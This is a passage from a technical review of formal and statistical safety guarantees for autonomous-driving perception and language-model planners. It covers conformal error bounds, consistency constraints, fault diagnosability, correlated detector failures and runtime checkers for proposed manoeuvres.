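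The researchers use a genetic algorithm to choose where to cut. In the follow-up, it starts with 1,000 random sets of cuts, keeps the better half, and recombines and mutates them for 100 generations. It favours cuts that give small bounds where the car spends most of its time and early in the run, since early uncertainty grows as the calculation proceeds. The search uses runs separate from the calibration runs. Otherwise the cuts would suit the calibration runs better than new runs, and the calibration and new runs would no longer be exchangeable.

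The proof is a reachable-set computation in a program called Verisig. At each step, the program takes the set of states the car could be in and computes the readings a perfect sensor would give. It widens these readings by the error bound for the current box, finds every command the controller could then issue, and uses the equations of motion to compute the next set of states. When the set straddles a border between boxes, the program splits it into branches and follows each one.

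The car can leave the computed sets only if the perception error has already exceeded a bound, which happens in at most 5% of runs. The car is therefore guaranteed to stay inside the sets for the whole run with probability at least 95%. If the sets contain no collisions, the car also avoids collisions with at least that probability.

### What the experiments gained

The first test was Mountain Car, a standard simulated problem in which an underpowered car has to roll back up one hill to gain enough speed to climb the other. A convolutional network estimated the car's position from a 400 by 600 pixel greyscale image, and a small neural controller set the thrust. The controller received the true velocity, because a single image does not show it. Waite and colleagues simulated 4,000 runs of 90 steps, using 500 to choose the boxes, 1,500 to calibrate the bounds, and 2,000 for testing.

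The table gives the widest reachable set over the 90 steps, on a track 1.8 units long.

| Bound on the position error | Widest reachable set | Average computing time |
|---|---|---|
| One for the whole track | 0.939 | 1,066 s |
| One for each time step | 0.225 | 1,044 s |
| Seven equal boxes | 0.203 | 9,745 s |
| Seven optimised boxes | 0.115 | 5,249 s |

With one global bound, the car could be anywhere in a stretch covering half the track, so the guarantee is too weak to be useful. Seven optimised boxes reduce this stretch to 6% of the track. Where the cuts fall matters as well as how many there are, since five equal boxes gave a width of 0.520 and four gave 0.230.

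The advantage over the time-based method is less impressive. In the follow-up, Geng and colleagues tuned that method with more runs, which reduced its widest set to 0.177. The gain from the boxes dropped from about a half to about a third, and the boxes took 256 hours of computing, against 48 for the time-based method. In the test runs, the error stayed within the seven boxes' bounds 95.2% of the time, against 94.2% for the time-based bounds. The 94.2% figure is consistent with the 95% guarantee, which allows for chance variation between calibration sets.

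The widths in the table cover starting positions between −0.51 and −0.49, but the calibration runs started anywhere between −0.55 and −0.45. If the failure rate over the full range is 5%, all the failures could fall within that middle fifth, where the rate would then be 25%. The theorem does not rule this out, though nothing suggests that it happened.

Waite and colleagues also trained the network on sharp images and then blurred the images in all 4,000 runs, to show that the method copes with unfamiliar noise. But the calibration and test runs had the same blur. The result confirms that a bound can be valid even when the network performs badly. It does not show that the bound would still hold after a change that followed calibration.

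In the second test, which was closer to driving, Geng and colleagues used equations to model a one-tenth-scale racing car that had to take a corner in a hallway using 21 lidar distances. A network and a tracking filter estimated the car's deviation from a reference path, and the controller set the steering fully left or fully right ten times a second. There were again 4,000 runs, each lasting five seconds.

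The boxes hardly helped here. The best total area of the reachable sets was 2.456 m², compared with 2.469 m² for the time-based method, and the proven clearance from the wall was about 21 cm instead of 20 cm. The error stayed within the bounds in 97.5% of test runs, above the required 95%, which suggests that the union bound over nine boxes made the error bounds larger than necessary.

Most of the computing time went on branches, because each change in steering direction splits the set again. Merging similar branches saves time but makes the sets larger. With at most 300 branches per step, the proof took 212 hours and showed a clearance of 21 cm. With at most 25, it took 49 hours and showed only 9 cm. The equations also assume that the tyres never slip, so the 95% does not account for skids.

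### When the detector misses the obstacle

For emergency braking, whether the obstacle is detected is a more pressing uncertainty than the error in its estimated position. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, replace the detector with a table of detection probabilities and calculate how likely the car is to stop in time.

They divide the approach to the obstacle into distance bins and count the detections in each. If the detector found the obstacle in 900 of a bin's 1,000 frames, the 95% confidence interval for its detection probability in that bin runs from about 88% to 92%. To be 95% confident in 40 such intervals at once, they would need 99.875% confidence in each, again by the union bound, and the intervals would be wider.

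The interval describes the average over the bin, but a detector usually does better at the near edge than at the far edge. Cleaveland and colleagues therefore fit a smooth curve of detection probability against distance and widen the interval at both ends by the amount the curve changes across the bin. A change of 6 percentage points would turn 88–92% into 82–98%. Narrower bins need less widening but contain fewer frames, so their confidence intervals start out wider.

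The result is an interval Markov decision process, a model that moves between discrete states with probabilities known only as ranges. A program called PRISM combines it with a model of the brakes and computes the lowest and highest probabilities of a safe stop.

Cleaveland and colleagues tested this in CARLA with the YOLO11 object detector and a red Toyota Prius as the obstacle. They collected 181,000 frames from 500 approaches at 6 m/s. Then they ran the braking system 500 times, starting from 50 m away at 20 m/s, and the car crashed in 330 of those runs. For every bin width they tried, the computed range contained the safety probability estimated from these runs. When they used the raw detection frequencies instead, the range never contained it. With confidence intervals but no widening, the range contained it only for small bins.

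A guarantee can therefore be valid even if the car crashes in two runs out of three. The method reliably estimates the risk, but someone still has to decide whether that risk is acceptable. The estimate can also be imprecise when the bins are wide, as Cleaveland and colleagues concede.

The proof requires that the detection probability changes across a bin by no more than the fitted curve does. A blind spot a few metres long could violate this without showing up in a smooth curve. The model also treats detections in successive frames as independent once the distance is known. Under this assumption, if each frame has a 10% chance of a miss, the probability of ten misses in a row is one in ten billion. But a detector that doesn't recognise an overturned lorry will probably miss it in all ten frames. The assumption caused no visible problems in CARLA, where the obstacle was always the same car.

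### Separate models for daylight and darkness

Pooling all the data into one model hides the conditions in which perception is worst. Watson and colleagues show this with TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that estimates an aircraft's position and heading relative to the taxiway centreline. Its heading estimates, sorted into three classes, were right for 91% of bright images and 54% of dark ones.

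They built a separate probabilistic model of the network's errors for each lighting condition and calculated the worst-case probability that the aircraft strays too far from the centreline. Each scenario lasted 20 time steps, and the aircraft had at least a 90% chance of starting centred and straight. The probability was 3.0% over two consecutive bright scenarios, 55.1% over two dark ones, and 32.3% when a bright scenario was followed by a dark one. A single model built from the pooled images gave 30.7%, which is about ten times too high for bright conditions and far too low for dark ones.

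Separate scenarios also make longer journeys manageable. Suppose that the probability of an error during one scenario is at most ε for every starting condition in some set. Suppose also that a vehicle that gets through the scenario always meets the same condition again at the end. Then the probability of an error somewhere in *k* scenarios is at most

1 − (1 − ε)^*k*.

For TaxiNet in bright light, Watson and colleagues proved this with ε = 0.01. The bound is 9.6% for ten scenarios and 63% for 100, where the union bound would give 100%. If bright and dark scenarios can follow each other in any order, ε rises to 0.306 and the bound is 84% for five scenarios.

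They applied the same method to a simulated racing car, with left turns, right turns and straights as the scenarios. From a good start, the worst-case probability of an error was 6.9% over four right turns and 33.8% over four left turns, so the car was much better suited to a clockwise track. For tracks that mix all three scenarios in any order, the smallest ε they found was 0.74. This is useless as a guarantee, but it helps the designer identify left turns as the problem.

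Watson and colleagues advise against taking the absolute figures too seriously, because their models of the vehicles are coarse. Another reason for caution is that they use raw frequencies from their datasets without confidence intervals, the same shortcut that never captured the true risk in the CARLA braking test. Using an interval for each entry in each scenario's model would address this, but would also widen the results.

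A designer also has to list the conditions in advance and collect labelled data for each. TaxiNet's two models allow the light to switch between bright and dark at the end of a scenario, but not to fade gradually, as it does at dusk. Watson and colleagues leave such continuous changes to future work.

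## Logical consistency constraints on what perception reports

Every error bound in the previous section came from comparing perception outputs with labelled data. A car in traffic has no labels, so it cannot measure its perception error, but it can check whether its outputs are consistent with each other. One object should have one class, a detected vehicle should not vanish between frames, and camera and lidar should agree on an object's distance. Engineers can write these relations as consistency constraints, and a runtime monitor can check them on every frame.

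### What a violation proves

If a constraint is true of every situation the car could meet, correct perception outputs will satisfy it. So if the outputs violate it, at least one of them must be wrong.

This short proof assumes much less than the guarantees in earlier sections, because it does not depend on the size of the network, on calibration data, or on whether the road resembles the training images. It still holds in unanticipated weather, where a statistical bound may no longer apply. If the constraint is true, every alarm indicates a real perception error. In the Tempe crash, a rule that an object keeps its class would have exposed the perception error, even though the car could not identify the object.

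A consistency check can prove that an error has occurred, but not that the readings are correct. Suppose the camera's distance error should never exceed 2 m and the lidar's 0.2 m. Two readings of the same car within these limits differ by at most 2.2 m. If the camera gives 30 m and the lidar gives 26 m, either a sensor has exceeded its limit or the software has matched readings from two different cars, and the check does not show which. If both sensors give 30 m and the car is really 24 m away, the check passes even though both readings are wrong.

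Constraints that always hold are hard to find. For example, the rule that a car cannot vanish between frames fails when a lorry passes in front of it. An engineer can add an exception for hidden cars, but the monitor then relies on perception to report the lorry. Physical limits are safer. If two vehicles never close at more than 60 m/s, a car that was 40 m away cannot be nearer than 34 m a tenth of a second later.

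Most of these constraints apply to a list of objects, which a vision-language-action model (VLA) does not produce. The nearest equivalent for a VLA is the requirement that its written reasoning agree with its trajectory.

### The requirements in ROAD-R

*ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022) added logical requirements to an existing set of 22 driving videos, each about eight minutes long. People had already drawn a box around each road user and traffic light and given it labels from a list of 41, made up of 10 kinds of agent (such as "pedestrian" or "bus"), 19 actions and 12 locations. A detector has to predict which labels apply to each box.

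The researchers wrote 243 constraints on these predictions. Of these, 214 forbid a pair of labels. For instance, a traffic light cannot be both red and green. *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) gives two other examples, that a motorbike cannot be a bus and that a traffic light cannot turn left. Another 27 constraints mostly link an action to the agents that can perform it, such as "if something is crossing, then it is a pedestrian or a cyclist". The last two require every box to have an agent, and every agent except a traffic light to have a location. Of the 2.2 trillion possible combinations of labels, about 5 million, or one in 440,000, satisfy all 243 constraints.

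Giunchiglia and colleagues kept only constraints that every human label in the dataset satisfied. They left out "pedestrians should cross at crossings" because real pedestrians don't always do so. They also had to drop "nothing moves towards the car and away from it at once", which is true of the world, because some of the human labels were wrong. Keeping a constraint that fits the labels but is false of the world is more worrying for a proof. The label list has no animals, so the rule that only pedestrians and cyclists cross holds in these videos, but it fails on real roads where deer cross. If the detector broke the rule on such a road, that would not prove it was wrong about the crossing.

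The team trained six detectors on the videos without using the constraints. A detector gives each label a score between 0 and 1 and reports the labels whose score exceeds a threshold. At every threshold tested, more than 90% of predictions broke at least one constraint, and at a threshold of 0.9 the share reached 99%. All six detectors sometimes reported a light as both red and green. More accurate detectors did not reliably break fewer constraints.

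Many of these violations are probably omissions rather than contradictions between labels. A prediction with no labels breaks exactly two constraints, the ones that require an agent and a location. Most predictions broke about two, and the share of predictions with violations was highest at the strictest threshold, where detectors report the fewest labels. Whatever the cause, nine predictions in ten violate a constraint, so proof that some output is wrong is of little use to the car. A monitor that braked at every violation would brake almost all the time.

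### Forcing the output to be consistent

One of two remedies Giunchiglia and colleagues tried adds a penalty during training for breaking constraints. Because training needs a number that changes smoothly, they replaced true and false with degrees of truth, which they calculated in three different ways. In the Łukasiewicz version, if a detector gives "red" a score of 0.8 and "green" a score of 0.7, the degree to which "not red or not green" holds is (1 − 0.8) + (1 − 0.7) = 0.5, capped at 1. The penalty is the shortfall from 1, also 0.5, and training pushes the two scores apart. For the best detector, the penalty raised accuracy from 30.78 to 31.78 on the dataset's scale of 0 to 100, but it did not significantly reduce the number of predictions with violations.

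The other remedy is an output layer that corrects the network's predictions. The layer passes the labels and the constraints to a MaxSAT solver, a program that satisfies every mandatory condition while breaking as few optional ones as possible. The 243 constraints are mandatory, and keeping each of the network's labels is optional. MaxSAT problems can be intractable, but with 41 labels the solver took at most about a millisecond.

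If the solver simply changes as few labels as possible, it can resolve "red 0.9, green 0.6" by deleting either colour, since each deletion is one change. This version lowered the accuracy of all six detectors. A better version minimises the total weight of the changes, giving a change more weight when the network is usually reliable on that label and confident in this case. If the network is equally reliable on both colours, deleting red has 1.5 times the weight of deleting green, so the solver deletes green. This version never reduced accuracy, but it added at most 0.18 points. When combined with the training penalty, it brought the best detector to 31.81, so nearly all of that detector's gain came from the penalty.

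The output layer formally guarantees, with almost no assumptions, that the reported labels satisfy all 243 constraints for every possible image. No other guarantee so far covers every image. But the property is so weak that violations can fall from over 90% of predictions to none while accuracy hardly changes. The solver corrects labels without using the image again, so if the light in the example above is really green, it deletes the correct label. If a box has no labels, the solver has to add an agent label, whatever the box contains.

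Correcting the output also removes evidence that the detector made an error. The original output, "red and green", proved that the detector was wrong about this light, but the planner receives only "red", with no sign of a problem. A car that uses such a layer should therefore pass the original violation to the planner along with the corrected labels.

### Choosing which detectors to trust

A car with several detectors can use their disagreements to decide which reports to accept. *Consistency-based Abductive Reasoning over Perceptual Errors of Multiple Pre-trained Models* (Leiva, Ngu and colleagues, 2025) treats this decision as abduction, the search for the hypothesis that best explains a set of observations. Here a hypothesis lists which detectors to trust on which classes. It might accept one detector's reports of cars but reject its reports of pedestrians.

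The method also uses rules, learned from each detector's training data, that flag reports likely to be wrong. Among the remaining reports, it looks for the hypothesis that keeps the most labels without too many contradictions. If *A*(*o*, *c*) is 1 when object *o* receives class *c* and 0 otherwise, the problem is to

maximise the sum of *A*(*o*, *c*) over all objects and classes,

subject to: conflicts ≤ δ, and at least one class for every object.

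A conflict is an object with two incompatible classes, and δ is the amount of conflict that the engineer will tolerate. Suppose three detectors report the following:

| Object | Detector A | Detector B | Detector C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sign | sign | pedestrian |
| 2 | nothing | nothing | pedestrian |
| 3 | nothing | nothing | pedestrian |
| 4 | car | car | nothing |

A majority vote would label object 1 a sign. If no conflicts are allowed, abduction has two main options. Rejecting C's pedestrian labels keeps two labels, for objects 1 and 4, and leaves objects 2 and 3 with none. Rejecting the sign labels from A and B keeps four labels, one for each object, so object 1 is labeled a pedestrian. If the engineer allows one conflict, the method can accept all the labels, and a tie-breaker gives object 1 the class with the highest confidence score.

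Leiva and colleagues justify keeping as many labels as possible by presuming that the detectors are well trained, so a good explanation involves few errors. If C tends to mistake posts for pedestrians, the same calculation gives three wrong labels. Nothing in the table distinguishes that case from one where C is right.

The tests used simulated aerial images of a city, not road scenes. Each of six detectors was trained in one condition, such as rain, snow or clear weather, and the 15 test sets mixed the conditions. On average, the exact version of the method scored about 13.6% higher than the best single detector on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that balances missed objects against wrong reports. F1 rose from 0.54 to 0.64 on one test set, and from 0.18 to 0.21 on the hardest, which is still very poor.

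In an August 2026 follow-up, abduction no longer had the large advantage over voting that it had in the first study. *Adversarially Robust Abductive Fusion of Pre-trained Transformer-based Perception Models* (Leiva, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used newer detectors and compared abduction with a vote among only the detectors that had reported the object. The vote averaged 0.64 and exact abduction 0.63.

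Abduction did better in a simulated attack that made three of the six detectors give the same wrong class. When the attack hit 90% of objects, abduction scored 0.42 and the vote scored 0.35. Leiva and colleagues attribute this to abduction accepting reports based on their consistency instead of counting votes. The error rules probably also contributed. They compare the network's internal representation of an object with typical examples of the reported class, and the attack seems to have changed the class but not that representation. Fog that makes a pedestrian look like a post would change both, so the result may not carry over to natural failures.

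Both studies also used information that a car would not have. In the first, the researchers matched each detection to the true objects in the image. In the follow-up's main tests, they removed detections that matched no true object. On the road, if one detector reported a pedestrian who wasn't there, the report would not conflict with anything and would increase the number of labels, so the optimisation would favour keeping it. Only the error rules could remove it. The follow-up lists automatic detection of such false reports as future work.

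Its last experiment shows that two detectors can agree on how to classify objects and still miss many vehicles. One detector was trained on colour aerial images of traffic and the other on infrared images of the same scenes. The researchers ran both on 500 images, half of each type. The detectors almost never gave the same object different classes, with an inconsistency rate of 0.0002, but the combined system missed about 42% of the vehicles and its F1 was only 0.67. When both detectors miss a vehicle, neither gives it a class, so the miss doesn't count as an inconsistency.

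### How many faults a system can trace

When a camera reports a pedestrian and the lidar reports an empty road, the disagreement shows that something is wrong but not which sensor to trust. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) distinguishes fault detection, which is finding that a fault exists, from fault identification, which is finding what has failed. Identification matters because the car might be able to ignore a failed camera safely but might have to stop if the lidar fails.

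Computer engineers studied this problem from the late 1960s for groups of processors that test each other. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2020) applies their results to perception. Each module tests some of the others and returns pass or fail for each. A working module always gives the right verdict, while a faulty one may give any verdict. A system is *t*-diagnosable if the verdicts identify every faulty module whenever there are at most *t* of them.

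With *n* modules, this requires

*n* ≥ 2*t* + 1.

To see why, suppose there are only 2*t* modules, in two groups of *t*, and each module passes the members of its own group and fails those of the other. The verdicts would be the same whether the first group is working and the second faulty, or the reverse. One more module removes this ambiguity. For example, with three modules and at most one fault, if A and B pass each other and both fail C, then C must be faulty, because if C were working, A and B would both be faulty.

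If every module tests every other, 2*t* + 1 modules are enough to identify up to *t* faulty ones. Otherwise, each module also needs at least *t* testers. Five modules in a ring, each testing only the next, are numerous enough for two faults but can identify only one. Suppose modules 1 and 2 are both faulty. Module 5 fails module 1, but module 2 may pass module 3, giving the same verdicts as if module 1 alone were faulty. A third condition rules out groups of modules that test too few modules outside the group.

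Real perception systems have fewer useful tests than their module count suggests. Antonante and colleagues give an example in which 11 modules estimate the car's position from satellite navigation, lidar, cameras, motion sensors and a map. A satellite reading fails one test if it puts the car in a lake on the map, and a camera image fails another if it is too dark. Eleven modules could in principle identify five faults, but these tests can identify only one, because one module is tested by only two others and a group of eight modules tests only one module outside the group.

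Comparing outputs over time adds more tests, since a car's position cannot jump between readings. In a smaller example, three modules each produced three readings within 0.02 s, and checks across time raised the number of identifiable faults from one to three. But each reading is counted as a separate module, so a module that stays faulty for all three readings counts as three faults, which is the limit. The extra checks therefore help with brief glitches but not with two modules that fail for longer.

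The assumption that working modules produce correct test results is also optimistic for sensors. A working lidar can receive no echo from a sheet of glass and so wrongly fail a camera that correctly reported the glass. Antonante and colleagues relaxed this assumption in the 2022 work by modelling tests as probabilistic, and derived bounds on the expected number of mistakes. They tested their monitors in a simulator on the obstacle detection of Baidu's Apollo driving system. The monitors typically ran in under 5 milliseconds, and in some scenarios they detected the failure early enough for the car to stop before an accident. The tests covered only failures that the researchers had chosen to recreate.

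No monitor can confirm while the car is driving that at most *t* modules are faulty. If A and B share a fault and C is working, A and B may pass each other and fail C. The method then identifies C as faulty, although it is the only module that is right. Shared errors are therefore more damaging than a gap in coverage, because they can produce a confident wrong diagnosis.

### When detectors fail together

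Suppose three detectors each miss 5% of pedestrians. If their errors are independent, all three miss the same pedestrian with probability 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or one in 8,000. A car that reacts whenever any detector reports a pedestrian would seem to miss 1/400 as many pedestrians as a car with one detector.

Now suppose a condition such as dense fog makes all three detectors miss the same 2% of pedestrians. The joint miss rate is then at least 2%, which is 160 times the rate for independent errors. Each detector can still have an overall miss rate of 5% if it misses about 3.1% of the remaining pedestrians, so testing each detector separately would not show whether their errors are independent. Adding more detectors that fail in the same fog would not bring the joint rate below 2%.

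The consistency check also loses much of its value. When one detector misses a pedestrian, at least one of the others would report that pedestrian 99.75% of the time if errors were independent, but only about 60% of the time under the shared condition. In the other 40% of misses, all three detectors report an empty road, so there is no disagreement to warn the car and it does not brake.

Engineers can measure how often detectors fail together, but this takes a lot of labelled data. To show with 95% confidence that the joint miss rate is no higher than 0.0125%, they would need about 24,000 separate encounters with pedestrians and no joint misses. The resulting statistical bound would hold only for roads that resemble the test roads. Any claim that agreement makes the car safe depends on this resemblance, although the proof from a violation did not.

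If the car settles disagreements among its three detectors by majority vote, it misses a pedestrian whenever at least two detectors do. Even with independent errors, this happens for 0.725% of pedestrians, 58 times as often as all three miss one. If the car instead reacts to any single report, it misses a pedestrian only when all three detectors do, but it also reacts to every detector's false alarms. If each detector independently reports a phantom in 1% of frames, the car would react to a phantom in about 3% of frames, or roughly every three seconds at ten frames a second. Requiring a report to persist for several frames would reduce these false alarms but delay the car's reaction to real pedestrians.

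### What different sensors add

Engineers usually address shared errors by combining sensors that work on different physical principles. Darkness impairs a camera but has little effect on lidar, which supplies its own light. Fog scatters the light that cameras and lidar both need, but radar waves pass through it. A single condition is therefore much less likely to blind all three than to blind three cameras. Disagreements between different kinds of sensors are also more informative.

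It reduces shared failures but cannot remove them. If the condition that blinds everything affects 0.1% of pedestrians instead of 2%, the joint miss rate is still at least eight times the rate for independent errors. Some causes of failure also lie outside the sensors. Networks trained on the same scenes may all fail on an object absent from those scenes, such as an overturned lorry, even if each sensor received a clear signal. The experiment with the colour and infrared detectors, which were trained on paired images, suggests this risk, although it did not give them two views of the same scene. A wrong map or a clock error can also affect every sensor at once.

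Sensors also measure different things, which limits how well they can check each other. A camera measures direction well and distance poorly. Hallyburton and Pajic (2025) found in *Assured Autonomy with Neuro-Symbolic Perception* that a lidar position could be wrong by more than 40 m while the object still overlapped almost perfectly with its outline in the camera image. They propose also comparing relations between objects. If the image shows a van in front of a truck and the lidar data place it behind, the two conflict even though each object matches its outline. They demonstrated this in detail on one simulated scene, which shows that the idea can work but not how often it would.

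Combining the sensors can also hide their disagreements from a language-model planner. In *Information Coordination as a Bridge*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) merge camera, lidar and radar reports into one list of objects before a language model reasons about the scene. On two public driving datasets, the sources agreed on about 98% of attributes after merging, but a consistent list can still omit a pedestrian. Their design records which sensors support each object and flags ambiguous attributes, so the language model can receive information about disagreements, but it receives no flag for a pedestrian that every sensor missed.

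## Checking a language model's manoeuvres before the car drives them

Even with an accurate list of objects, a language model can choose a bad manoeuvre. It might steer the car into a lane that another car is about to enter, or accelerate towards a queue. Because the model is far too large to verify, researchers treat its output as a proposal. A much smaller program, the checker, then accepts, changes or rejects the proposal. The safety proof covers only the checker, and it applies only if the checker has correct information about the road and traffic.

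Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *Empowering Autonomous Driving with Large Language Models*, tested an early version of this check on a simulated three-lane highway. GPT-4 chose a lane, and a trajectory optimiser looked for steering and acceleration commands that would keep the car in that lane and outside the range of positions predicted for each of the other vehicles. If it found none, GPT-4 had to choose again. If no lane worked, the car stayed in its lane and braked. The car had no collisions in five runs with more than 300 decisions, while a comparison system with a simpler safety rule crashed in four of its five runs. The check assumed that the predicted ranges always contained the other vehicles' true positions, and the emergency braking ignored any car behind.

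### From ranked manoeuvres to reachable sets

Lin and colleagues use reachable sets for the check. In one of their German urban scenes, the car was approaching traffic lights at 7.7 m/s with another lane to its right, and the user's command was "drive faster". GPT-4o returned three manoeuvres in order of preference:

1. accelerate and move to the right lane
2. keep the current speed and move to the right lane
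3. slow down and stay in the lane

For the first manoeuvre, the checker calculated everywhere the car could be at each tenth of a second over the next 2.5 s, and removed the positions that overlapped with the predicted position of the vehicle ahead. At 2.4 s none remained, so every way of carrying out the manoeuvre would have led to a collision if the prediction was right. The second manoeuvre failed the same way. For the third, some positions remained at every step, and a conventional planner found a path through them.

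The result of the check depends on how the checker predicts other traffic. The checker can use each vehicle's most likely path, which in the highway tests meant continuing at constant speed. A manoeuvre that passes this check can still end in a crash if the vehicle ahead brakes hard. Set-based prediction instead covers every position that a vehicle could reach within assumed limits, such as a maximum acceleration of 12 m/s².

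Set-based prediction is safer, but the sets grow quickly. A vehicle accelerating at 12 m/s² could be 15 m ahead of its constant-speed position after 1.6 s and 54 m ahead after 3 s. This is probably why Lin and colleagues predicted the most likely paths 3 s ahead but the sets only 1.6 s ahead.

### Why the car also needs a fallback

Overestimating where other cars could be is cautious, but doing the same for the automated car is not. The checker models the automated car as a point that can accelerate by up to 6 m/s² along the road and 4 m/s² across it. This model can do everything the real car can, but also some things it can't, such as sliding sideways without turning. An empty reachable set therefore proves that a manoeuvre is impossible, but a non-empty one may contain only positions that the real car could not reach. After the checker accepts a manoeuvre, the planner still has to find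 a drivable path, and the car needs an alternative in case no such path exists.

A path that is clear for 1.6 s may still end just behind a stationary lorry. The design therefore computes a fail-safe plan in parallel that leads to a state in which the car can remain safe indefinitely. This could be a standstill or, on a motorway, following the vehicle ahead with a cruise controller proved to be safe.

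The argument is by induction. Suppose the car has a fail-safe plan now. It starts a new manoeuvre only if it has a fail-safe plan for what comes afterwards, and otherwise it carries out the plan it already has. Either way, it has a fail-safe plan at the next step, and so at every later step. The car therefore stays safe even if the language model hallucinates or the connection to it drops. This holds only if the car starts with a fail-safe plan and other road users stay within the assumed limits and follow the traffic rules that the plan relies on.

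In the German scene, the third manoeuvre avoided collisions even with set-based prediction, but it failed when Lin and colleagues added three traffic rules. The car was too close to the vehicle ahead to stop safely if that vehicle braked suddenly. It could increase the gap in time only by braking abruptly, and another rule forbids abrupt braking without good reason. The car therefore followed its fail-safe plan and braked to a standstill.

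### Success rates and computing times

Lin and colleagues tested the system with GPT-4o in highway-env, an open-source traffic simulator. They compared it with DiLu, a language-model planner that draws on a memory of earlier drives but has no formal check. Each percentage in the first three columns is based on 30 six-second runs, three for each of ten traffic set-ups.

| Planner | Collision-free, four lanes, lighter traffic | Collision-free, four lanes, dense traffic | Collision-free, five lanes, dense traffic | Share of steps on the fallback |
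|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 93.3% | 53.3% | 76.7% | none |
| Checker, most likely paths | 83.3% | 73.3% | 83.3% | 6.5–7.3% |
| Checker, most likely paths and traffic rules | 100% | 96.7% | 100% | 25.0–26.1% |
| Checker, set-based prediction | 100% | 100% | 100% | 3.8–7.9% |
| Checker, set-based prediction and traffic rules | 100% | 100% | 100% | 25.8–26.9% |

With set-based prediction, the car had no collisions in 180 runs. The runs total only 18 minutes of driving, so the proof is much better evidence than the test. The runs also did not test the fallback that the proof relies on, because highway-env has no emergency manoeuvres. Lin and colleagues instead used its "slower" command with stronger braking.

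A checker helps less when its predictions are poor. When the checker used the most likely paths and no traffic rules, the car crashed in five of the 30 runs in lighter traffic, compared with two for DiLu. This difference could easily be due to chance, but it shows that adding a checker doesn't guarantee an improvement.

The rules also slowed the car. With set-based prediction in lighter traffic, they reduced the average distance travelled from 113.6 m to 85.6 m, because the car used the fallback in about a quarter of time steps. Lin and colleagues attribute much of this to the simulator, which often started the car too close to the vehicle ahead. Without the rules, the car obeyed the ban on unnecessary hard braking in only about half of time steps.

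They also ran the check on 800 scenes of recorded urban traffic. On average, at least one of GPT-4o's three suggestions passed in 99.8% of scenes. But in this test the checker was given the other vehicles' recorded future movements, which a car on the road would have to predict, and it did not apply the traffic rules.

GPT-4o took 5.56 s on average to answer, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 77 m. A much smaller model from the Qwen3 family, running locally, took 0.67 s. The safety check took 0.033 s. Checking all 12 combinations of manoeuvres was faster than waiting for the language model, so the car could find a safe manoeuvre without the model, which contributes only a preference among the safe options.

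### Calibrating a set of candidate paths

*SafePath* (Doula, Mühlhäuser and Sanchez Guinea, 2025) checks a language model's paths with a second language model and conformal prediction. The first model, a version of GPT-3.5 fine-tuned on driving data, writes four candidate paths for the next three seconds, each with its reasoning. The system presents these paths to the second model as a multiple-choice question and reads the probability that the model assigns to each answer. It keeps every path whose probability meets a threshold, which Doula and colleagues set using 5,000 examples.

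If one path remains, the car follows it. If several remain and are all similar, it follows the one predicted to hit the fewest other road users. If they differ too much, or none remains, a human takes over.

The guarantee consists of two theorems. For a scene *x*, let *S*(*x*) be the set of safe paths, meaning those that avoid collisions, obey traffic law and keep a safe distance from other road users. Let *C* be the subset of the candidates that the system keeps at confidence level 1 − α. If the data used for training and calibration contain only safe paths, the first theorem states that

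Pr[*C* contains at least one path in *S*(*x*)] ≥ 1 − α.

The second theorem takes this inequality as its premise and concludes that the path chosen by the procedure above also satisfies

Pr[*p*_final is in *S*(*x*)] ≥ 1 − α.

Both theorems depend on more than their stated assumptions. Conformal prediction can keep a safe path only if the candidates include one, and the first model might write four unsafe paths. When Doula and colleagues measured how often the set contained the correct path, they added the recorded human path to the candidates, so the test could not reveal this problem.

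The second theorem also requires that similar paths are either all safe or all unsafe. The software measures similarity by comparing text representations of the paths, and two paths half a metre apart could have almost identical representations even if only one of them hits a cyclist. If, for example, the set contains a safe path in 90% of scenes and the car picks a safe one in 80% of those, the chosen path is safe in only 72% of scenes, even though the first theorem's 90% guarantee holds.

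Measured coverage was also below the target at every level tested. The sets contained the correct path in 87% of cases when the target was 90%, and in 37% when it was 50%. With GPT-4o as the second model, the sets at the 90% target kept an average of 4.82 of the five paths, so the filter removed almost nothing. The 77% reduction in planning uncertainty that Doula and colleagues report is the drop from more than four paths to one, which any rule for picking a single path would achieve.

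The collision results are better. On nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 real driving scenes, the planned paths had an average collision rate of 0.13%, compared with 0.44% for GPT-Driver, a language-model planner without calibration, 0.27% for the vision-language system DriveVLM and 0.22% for VAD-Base, the best baseline. The traffic was recorded, so it could not react to the planned paths. In highway-env, Doula and colleagues report a success rate of 98%, against 73% for GPT-Driver, over ten sequences of 100 frames. A success rate over ten sequences could only be a multiple of 10%, so the figure presumably counts individual decisions.

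It is unclear how much of this improvement comes from calibration. The main text gives the 0.13% result for α = 0.3 and 0.20% without calibration. The appendix instead gives 0.20% for the calibrated system at α = 0.3, and 0.13% at α = 0.5, where the theorem guarantees a safe path only half the time. The final collision check had a clearer effect. At α = 0.5, replacing it with a random choice from the set gave a collision rate of 0.37%. Choosing the path the second model rated most likely gave 0.41%, so the language model's confidence was a poor guide to safety.

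Doula and colleagues set the similarity threshold at 0.85 for the collision tests so that the system never called on a human. At a threshold of 0.95 with α = 0.1, it would have called on one in 35% of cases. The proof assumes that the human always acts safely, which is optimistic for a passenger who has to take over within a three-second plan.

### An exact distance from an inexact speed

For some manoeuvres, engineers can write the check as a formula. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, did this in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. Their framework, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), gives each road user duties such that no collision occurs if everyone fulfils them. A car following another has to keep a gap of at least

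*d* = *v*_r ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*_r + ρ*a*)² / 2*b*_r − *v*_f² / 2*b*_f,

or zero if the result is negative. Here *v*_r and *v*_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the rear car accelerates at *a* until it responds and then brakes at only *b*_r, while the front car brakes at *b*_f, the hardest braking considered possible.

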